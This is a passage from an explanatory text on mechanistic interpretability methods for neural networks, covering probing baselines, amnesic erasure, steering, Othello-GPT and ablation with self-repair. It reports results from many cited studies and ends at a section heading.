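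The result of a probe on unit 2 could mislead us too. If the inputs are independent random digits, the best guess for the sum of the first two is two thirds of the total, which gives an R² of 0.67. The probe would therefore predict this sum fairly well, even though unit 2 never computes it separately.

Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the example proves that a property can be perfectly decodable and still have no effect, but not that this is common in trained networks.

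### Control tasks and untrained networks

A high score may also come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech, such as a singular noun. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. "Cabinet" might always be an adverb, for example. Grammar is no help in predicting such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

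$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe can memorise most of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech. The linear probe does almost as well with much less capacity to memorise.

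Another baseline is an untrained network. When Hewitt and Liang put a layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3%, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. By accuracy alone, training had added almost nothing to that layer. But selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the random one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the random layer mostly identified the word and looked up its usual part of speech, which was harder to do on the second layer. (With many random networks, researchers can turn this comparison into a statistical test.)

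Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. When Geiger and colleagues probed BERT for the relations between pairs of words such as "every" and "no", selectivity was near zero, because there are so few pairs that any probe can memorise them. For whole phrases, the control task was so hard that probes did no better than guessing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that its new type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The labels depend on the word's identity, which the activations contain.

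A useful control therefore targets the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

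Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode" means "make decodable", but high selectivity does not show that the network uses the property. Unit 1 in the addition network would easily pass a control task. Its value is 5 for both (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 7), so a probe that receives only that value cannot memorise a separate random label for each input.

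### The information was already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more fundamental objection. Suppose a probe's purpose is to measure how much information the activations $R$ contain about a property $T$. Information theory defines this as

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is our uncertainty about the property and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If half of all head nouns are plural, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. The sentence $S$ settles the question, so it contains 1 bit of information about the number of its head.

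A layer computes its activations from the sentence, and processing cannot add information about $T$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations determine the sentence, and the two quantities are equal. Every such layer contains exactly 1 bit about the head's number, even in an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. They also reject the preference for simple probes, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the information and a better probe gives a tighter one.

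The usual reply is that probes should measure how easy the information is to extract or, in Baker and colleagues' terms, whether its format is usable. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a meaningful goal, though they point out that ease is hard to define. Their results show why it matters. They used powerful probes to compare BERT's activations with static word vectors in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five. BERT's activations identify the word, so in principle they can't contain less information than the static vectors. In the other six languages, the probes must therefore have failed to extract all the information in the activations. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but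 by at most 12%.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how easily a property can be extracted from activations by counting the bits needed to send its labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, sender and receiver train identical probes as the labels arrive, and each new label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave it. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.01. If probes on two layers both reach 97% accuracy, but one gets there after 200 examples and the other after 20,000, the labels take fewer bits to send with the first layer's activations. The measure still depends on the type of probe, so it does not show whether the property is easy for the network itself to extract.

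### How high is a high score?

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns what the input gives away into a baseline. The floor is the score that someone could get from a simple description of the input, which the researcher chooses in advance. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

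Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for how precise the studies were as a group. On familiar data, the probe's R² was 0.64, the floor was 0.01 and the ceiling was 0.82, so $U$ was 0.78. On a different kind of data, the R² fell to 0.40 because the data contained less information, not because the network had lost the quantity. The ceiling fell to 0.47 and the floor rose to 0.09, so $U$ was 0.82.

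Garg also calculated floors for four well-known studies that probed language models and a network trained on Othello. Some of the original claims hold up much better than others.

| What the probe predicts | Simple description of the input | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations within New York City (Llama 2, largest model) | Short letter sequences in the name | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Whether each Othello square is black, white or empty (linear probe) | Who placed each disc, ignoring later flips | 0.80 | 0.74 |
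| Whether each square is mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | The same | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training on number comparisons | Letter and word sequences | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education and social status | Word sequences in the conversation | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

(The first row gives R² and the others give accuracy.) The probes for user attributes may have detected something the model inferred, but the conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, so a simple text classifier does about as well. The truth probe is more impressive, because wording that reveals the answer to a number comparison would not help with Spanish vocabulary.

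The choice of floor makes a big difference. For places around the world, letter sequences alone reach an R² of 0.61, and Barenholtz's static vectors for Wikipedia entries reached 0.79. The smallest Llama 2 model scores about 0.87. If the ceiling is 1, that is 67% of the way up from the first floor but only 38% of the way up from the second. Which floor is fairer depends on the question, since the Wikipedia vectors contain facts about a place that its name does not.

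### Properties that the task does not need

None of these baselines tests whether the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how serious this gap is by making a property useless during training. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks learned only from pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. Others learned from an equal number of ordinary pairs. The researchers did the same for the number of the subject and of the object, and then probed all the networks. These are the results for one type of network, where guessing would give 50%:

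| Property | Probe accuracy after ordinary training | Probe accuracy when the property never varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe cannot have done this by memorising words, because the words that revealed the property in its test sentences did not occur in its training sentences. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for networks with ordinary training. This was still above chance, and in a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded properties that were pure noise with respect to their task.

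The filtering was imperfect, since the automatic tense labels matched those in the probing data only 89% of the time. But the few sentences that slipped through could hardly explain why the two columns are so similar. The result is harder to apply to language models, because their training task is so broad that almost any property of a sentence helps predict some later word.

### Two tests of use from 2026

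Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied language models solving 800 problems in maths, science and everyday reasoning. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would get a problem right, and then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time on average, so the models seemed to share a signal of correctness. When the researchers removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed.

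The contrast is less striking than it looks. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared signal was already weak. The 1.5% comes from the only five problems that all 14 models in the main group solved. On 224 problems that at least ten of them solved, the figure was 5.5%. There is also no obvious reason for a model to use such a signal when producing its answer. Easy problems may produce both a recognisable pattern of activations and a correct answer, which would make difficulty a confounder.

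In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2, a Google language model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a much better probe, which could tell true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

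Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and random ones 1%. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% and 8.5%). A comparison over five runs shows what kind of reliance matters:

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
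|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's readings | 17.6% |
| 16 features shared by the probe and the model | 12.1% |
| 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's direction changes some of the model's answers, but fewer than one in five. The features most aligned with that direction have little effect, partly because alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. Selecting features by how much they contributed to the probe's readings worked better than requiring the model to share them. The study therefore shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, at least in one layer of one model, though some of what the probe relied on may still matter to the model.

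### What probes remain good for

Belinkov concludes that probes support relative claims better than absolute ones. They can show that a property is easier to extract from layer 10 than from layer 2, or after training than before. They also help engineers choose which activations to reuse for another task. A score far above a well-chosen baseline is evidence that the network has processed the input in a relevant way. For instance, the Othello network's score of 0.99 is hard to explain unless the network works out which discs have flipped.

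Probes are also useful for finding places to intervene. Beckmann and colleagues could change a network's representation of a taxi's position because they had first located it in the activations. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. This is evidence that the model uses the information about number, which the probe's accuracy alone could not provide. But a researcher has to choose in advance which property to look for, so a probe won't reveal a structure that nobody has thought of.

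### When a probe fails

A probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer, used too few examples or used too simple a probe. Suppose a network marks a plural head noun by activating exactly one of two units, and a singular head noun by activating both or neither. A linear probe can classify at most three of these four patterns correctly, although one more layer of the network could read the grammatical number perfectly.

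Similarly, the Othello network encoded the board in terms of the player whose turn it was, so a linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored only 0.74. A "mine" disc is black on black's turns and white on white's, so finding its colour means combining two facts, as with the two units. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 0.99.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that activations can affect an answer even when a probe extracts little from them. They trained a transformer to count black shapes in an image. They then ran it on an image of one square, replacing the activations at the square's position with those from an image of the same square and a second shape. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes could not accurately predict the count from activations at such positions. In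 the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but replacing the activations no longer changed the answer.

The dataset had only 1,000 images, and each position had 768 activations, so the probes may have had too little data to find a complicated pattern. But they succeeded in the final layers, which suggests that the count was at least harder to extract in earlier layers. The middle layers may also have held something other than the count, such as partial information about the other shapes, which later layers turned into a number. In images with three or four shapes, copying one position often raised the answer without restoring the full count, which fits that explanation.

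## Erasing a property from the activations, or adding it

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. To test whether the network uses the property the probe predicts, researchers can remove the activations' component along that direction while the network runs, or push the activations further along it.

### Projecting out a direction

Let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it from the activations $h$ means subtracting their projection:

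$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

With activations of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8), the projection is 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 times the direction leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which has a projection of zero. The probe now gives the same answer for every sentence, but a different probe might still find the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection therefore repeats the removal:

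1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project out the directions that it uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Stop when new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this method to test which properties BERT needs in order to predict words. They erased each property from BERT's final layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Removing hundreds of directions does damage regardless of what those directions encode, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because in this test the input included the word to be predicted.

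| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the starts of phrases far more accurately than guessing would (59%), yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use this property at that layer, though earlier layers might. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of erasure.

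The first row shows little, because random removal did nearly as much damage. In another control, the researchers restored the erased labels and retrained the output layer. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the erasure had removed other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests and compared methods that change the activations less. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activations of all other words to the average for words with that label, so it removes 12 to 45 directions instead of hundreds.

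| Property | Iterative projection | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With iterative projection, random removal did more damage than erasure in two of the three tests, so those two tests are not evidence that BERT uses the erased properties. Mean projection did more damage than its control in every test, and LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. BERT seems to use all three properties, but losing the grammatical relations lowered its performance by about 15 points, not 85.

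### Refitting the probe

Many studies remove only the probe's own direction and treat the change in accuracy as a test of whether the network needs the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this fails, using a layer with two identical activations, $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is 1 if the head noun is plural and 0 if it is singular. If the probe reads the first activation, projecting out its direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second activation without any loss.

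Suppose two activations both encode the number of the head noun, and an experiment erases it from only the first. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first activation, so a collapse is evidence that the network uses the erased copy. If the later layers use the second activation instead, accuracy stays the same even though the network depends on the noun's number. Neither result shows whether the network could do the task without this information, because the second activation still contains it.

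The remedy is to train a new probe after the removal and see whether it fails. Jiang did this for small networks trained on three tasks: tracking the depth of nested brackets, tracking the order of three items as they are rearranged, and parity (saying after each digit whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far). In a transformer that tracked brackets, a probe read the depth with 100% accuracy before and after Jiang removed its direction, yet the removal reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third. On the other two tasks, removing the direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which researchers might have taken as a sign that the networks did not need the property.

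Jiang then used iterative projection and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The damage is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost, so a value of 1 means it lost all of it.

The result reversed. On parity and the ordering task, erasure lowered the small networks' scores by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while erasing random subspaces lowered them by at most 0.04. Jiang also tested two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after further training on parity. Erasure lowered their scores by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces.

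These two figures should be treated with some caution. Erasure was incomplete, since new probes still reached 54% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. The results also varied widely over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The contrast was weaker on the bracket task, because removing 256 random directions, a third of the layer, alone lowered Pythia's score by 0.42. In the parity task, the erased property is the answer the network has to give, and it was erased in the last few layers, so we would expect some harm. The experiment is good evidence that removing a single direction is a bad test, but weaker evidence about how networks use intermediate structures.

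The refit check also covers only the kind of probe the researcher refits, which here was linear. A network that marks a plural head by activating exactly one of two units would pass the check while still encoding whether the head is plural. In one of Jiang's runs, a small network still solved parity after 23 directions had been erased and linear probes had fallen to chance, possibly because it kept the answer in a nonlinear form. Nonlinear erasure does not easily solve this problem. Jiang cites work in which blocking one kind of nonlinear probe did not block another.

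Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, found an even clearer case of information surviving erasure. They tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and erased the correct answer from the layer just before the final classifier. In one model, the accuracy of probes for the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%, so the final classifier could still read the answer from that layer. They also erased the two features that determine the answer, and accuracy hardly changed. This does not show that the model ignored those features, because they may have survived erasure too.

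### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention on a property can fail by changing too little or too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both failures. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, is something else.)

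Incomplete erasure can hide the fact that a network uses a property, because the network may still use the information that remains. Erasure can also remove other information the network needs, so accuracy may fall even if the network doesn't use the property. Stronger interventions usually remove more of the property, but also more of the other information.

To measure both quantities, Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes on sentences that they had not used to design the interventions. If $\hat{P}$ is the validation probe's prediction after the intervention and $P^*$ is the ideal one, then for an edit that switches the property to another value,

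$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*),$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the two predictions. Suppose we edit the activations for "The key to the cabinet" to make the head plural. If the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the ideal prediction is 50% for each value, and Canby and colleagues double the distance so that the scale still runs from 0 to 1. A probe that still gives "plural" 0.8 is 0.3 away from the ideal, so completeness is 0.4. Selectivity is calculated in a similar way from how far the predictions for another property move. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

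They tested six methods on BERT with the agreement sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. The target was the number of the subject, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb. These are four of the results for the final layer, each at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the number, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
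| FGSM | Switches the number, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Erases the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Switching was more reliable than erasing in every layer. Nonlinear methods switched best in the first nine layers, and AlterRep in the last three. AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour, making BERT choose the wrong verb form in nearly every sentence. We would expect this specific error if BERT used the subject's number. But at the final layer, just before BERT fills in the verb, the switched information may be the verb's form rather than the subject's number.

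The way completeness was measured may partly explain the low scores for erasure. Every English noun has a grammatical number, so no real sentence corresponds to the erased activations, and the validation probes had not been trained on anything like them. *LIBERTy* (2026) similarly restricts LEACE to properties that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease, because erasing a property like gender or occupation has no clear meaning.

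Another check for collateral damage is to measure performance on a task that should not need the property. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed the direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Its accuracy on written navigation puzzles fell by 27.6 points, while its accuracy on logic expressions rose by 5.6. Removing any of 101 random directions produced a smaller contrast. The damage was therefore not general, although a single direction is unlikely to contain all of the model's information about space.

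### When the probe and the network read different copies

Switching a property can fail for the same reason as removing one direction. If a layer stores a parse tree twice, the probe may read one copy while later layers use the other. An edit based on the probe then changes a copy that the later layers don't use, so the output stays the same. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found that BERT stores syntax redundantly. They estimated how much information each half of a word's activations held about its depth in the parse tree. The halves held 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information, like the bit), and together they held only 2.7, so most of the information was in both.

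Their solution was a dropout probe. A random part of the activations is hidden at each training step, so the probe has to learn to use every copy of the information about the parse. They then used the probe to change the activations until it output a different parse. In "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", for instance, only the women are tall under one parse, while the men are tall too under another.

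An earlier study had found no sign that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used syntax. But when researchers used dropout probes to insert a parse, the model's answers shifted towards that parse. General damage to the model would not have moved the answers in opposite directions for opposite parses. Inserting the correct parse also improved answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?" This meets Harding's test for misrepresentation, which is that correcting an internal error should correct the output.

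Two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, showed no effect. But they gave the same answer to every ambiguous test sentence before any edit, so this test was unlikely to detect any use of syntax.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one:

$$h' = h + a\,w,$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the push. If pushing along a "plural" direction makes "are" more likely, the later layers respond to that direction. It does not follow that the model normally relies on it. Suppose a unit has a large weight in the score for "are" but is zero on every ordinary sentence. Setting it to 10 would produce "are" every time, yet it has never helped the model choose a verb. To show normal reliance, we also need evidence that the activations vary along the direction on ordinary inputs, and that removing this variation changes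 the output.

Researchers often steer with a direction that they found by training a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, showed that the best direction for detecting a concept is generally not the best one for steering it. They compared a range of directions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. At one end was the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, which runs from the average activations for texts without the concept to the average for texts with it. Towards the other end, the direction increasingly takes account of how much the activations vary among texts of the same kind:

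$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes that variation, $I$ is the identity matrix, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the variation more weight.

A simplified case shows why the two uses differ. Suppose one activation is the sum of a truth signal and a topic signal, and a second activation holds only the topic signal. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, leaving only the truth signal. But if the later layers respond only to the first activation, changing the second has no effect, so a push along the probe's direction has about 71% of the effect of a push of the same length on the first activation alone.

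Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same side effect, meaning the same average change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 but produced only 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. So if steering along a probe's direction has little effect, the model may still use the concept, and the researcher may have steered in the wrong direction.

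### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these methods is on a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a straight line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 symbols, with no information about the board or the rules.

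The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it. That network still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full set. Nonlinear probes read the contents of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

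To test whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so a network that uses the board should then predict a specific new set of moves. They made the edit at the latest move in the game, in every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring in information about the old board from earlier moves. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have led to it.

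There was a possible objection to the probes. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a nonlinear probe might have worked out the board by itself from a record of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered it by showing that a linear probe is enough when it labels discs as "mine" or "theirs". They could then edit the board by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" in each layer. This table gives the average number of mistakes in the predicted set of legal moves, judged by the edited board:

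| Edit | No change to the activations | Original method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because damage is very unlikely to produce the right moves for a different board. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced the mistakes from 1.69 to 0.49.

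Researchers still disagree about what the edits establish. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the original edits do not fit their own definition, which requires a model of the world at a single cut through the network. They suggest that the layers build the board gradually and use it as they go. *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies networks trained on several versions of the game, warns that editing every layer may push the activations too far. It also found that a probe for one version's board could edit another version's board about as well as that version's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

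*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates its internal board, then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This started at about the thirtieth move and became more common as the board filled up. By then most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could find them without the full board. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, with only 0.11 mistakes on average. The network therefore seems to use its board throughout the game, but probably alongside other mechanisms.

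## Removing parts of the network, and how the rest compensates

The edits to Othello-GPT's board relied on probes to find the right directions. Ablation, which removes part of a network, doesn't need a probe because researchers don't have to know what the part encodes. The part may be a neuron, which produces a single activation, or an attention head, one of several units in an attention layer that each bring in information from other words. It may also be a whole block, such as an attention layer.

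### What to put in its place

A network needs a value for every activation, so removing a part means replacing its activations with other values. Suppose a neuron has the value 8 when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular. Each value that could replace these tests something different.

| Replacement | Value in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the part adds nothing to the running total? |
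| Mean | 6, if half of the subjects are plural | What happens if the part stops varying with the input? |
| Value from a random input | 4 or 8 | What happens if the part responds to an unrelated input? |
| Value from a matched input | 4 for a plural subject, 8 for a singular one | Does the part carry the difference between these two inputs? |
| Optimised constant | Whichever constant does the least damage | How well could the network do without any information from this part? |

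*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be neutral for the network. In the example, zero lies beyond the value for singular subjects, so the later layers may respond as if the subject were extremely singular. The neuron never takes the mean value, 6, either. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some researchers therefore prefer values from other inputs. The neuron does take these values, but they may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from the sentence.

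Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a part's output does damage. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows how important the part was. To isolate it, they search for the constant that keeps the network's predictions closest to the original ones. No constant contains information about the input, so if zero or the mean does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

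They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median attention head or layer, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as using values from random inputs. Most of the damage in a typical ablation on this task therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

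An optimised constant can also mislead. If every test sentence has a plural subject, the best constant for our neuron is 8, and removing the neuron will seem harmless because the constant still indicates a plural subject. The mean has the same problem, so the test sentences need to vary in the property the researchers are studying.

### Two logic gates

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two logic gates to show why ablation, which tests whether a part is necessary, can disagree with copying in activations from another input, which tests whether a part is sufficient. Suppose parts A and B are both active for plural subjects and both feed into part C, which makes the verb plural. C needs a signal from either A or B if it is an OR gate, and from both if it is an AND gate.

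| Test | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the run on "The keys to the cabinet" | Still "are", because B is enough | Changes to "is" |
| Copy A from that run into the run on "The key to the cabinet" | Changes to "are" | Still "is", because B gives no signal |

The OR gate is a case of overdetermination, so removing one part at a time would miss both A and B. With an AND gate, copying in one part at a time would miss them both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found both kinds of gate among the parts of a language model that solve the task with Mary and John, along with a third kind in which the contributions add up.

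The patching-ablation dissociation theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* applies when the contributions of a network's parts add up to the output score. Patching a part, which means copying in its value from another input, changes the score by the difference between the part's contributions on the two inputs, while removing the part changes the score by its contribution on the current input alone. The size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other, so the same part can look decisive in one test and dispensable in the other.

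For example, suppose a model outputs "are" when a score is positive and "is" when it is negative. Two parts each contribute +1 to the score on "The keys to the cabinet" and −0.5 on "The key to the cabinet", so the totals are +2 and −1. Copying either part's contribution from the first phrase into the second raises the second total to +0.5, and the model outputs "are". Removing either part's contribution from the second phrase only raises the total to −0.5, so the model still outputs "is".

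The study found a similar pattern in a small trained transformer. Replacing one layer's output with its output from a matched input flipped the answer in 85% of cases. When the researchers edited the same layer's weights to remove the relevant information, the network still got 57% of answers right.

The theorem assumes that removing one part leaves the contributions of all the others unchanged. In real networks, they often change.

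### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the smallest GPT-2, three attention heads called name movers do much of the copying of the right name to the output in the task with Mary and John. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the margin between the scores of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

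When later parts of a network make up for some of the effect of an ablation, this is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B and other models. Many heads in later layers showed it, but it was imperfect, so removing them still had a small effect.

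Self-repair seemed to have several causes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair after the loss of the name movers to two heads that normally lower the score of the word the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, so the right name loses less of its score. This mechanism differs from that of the backup heads. Another cause is normalisation, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. If an ablation makes the total smaller, the rescaling increases the effect of everything that remains. The most systematic study as of 2024 concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

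### Ablation as a dose

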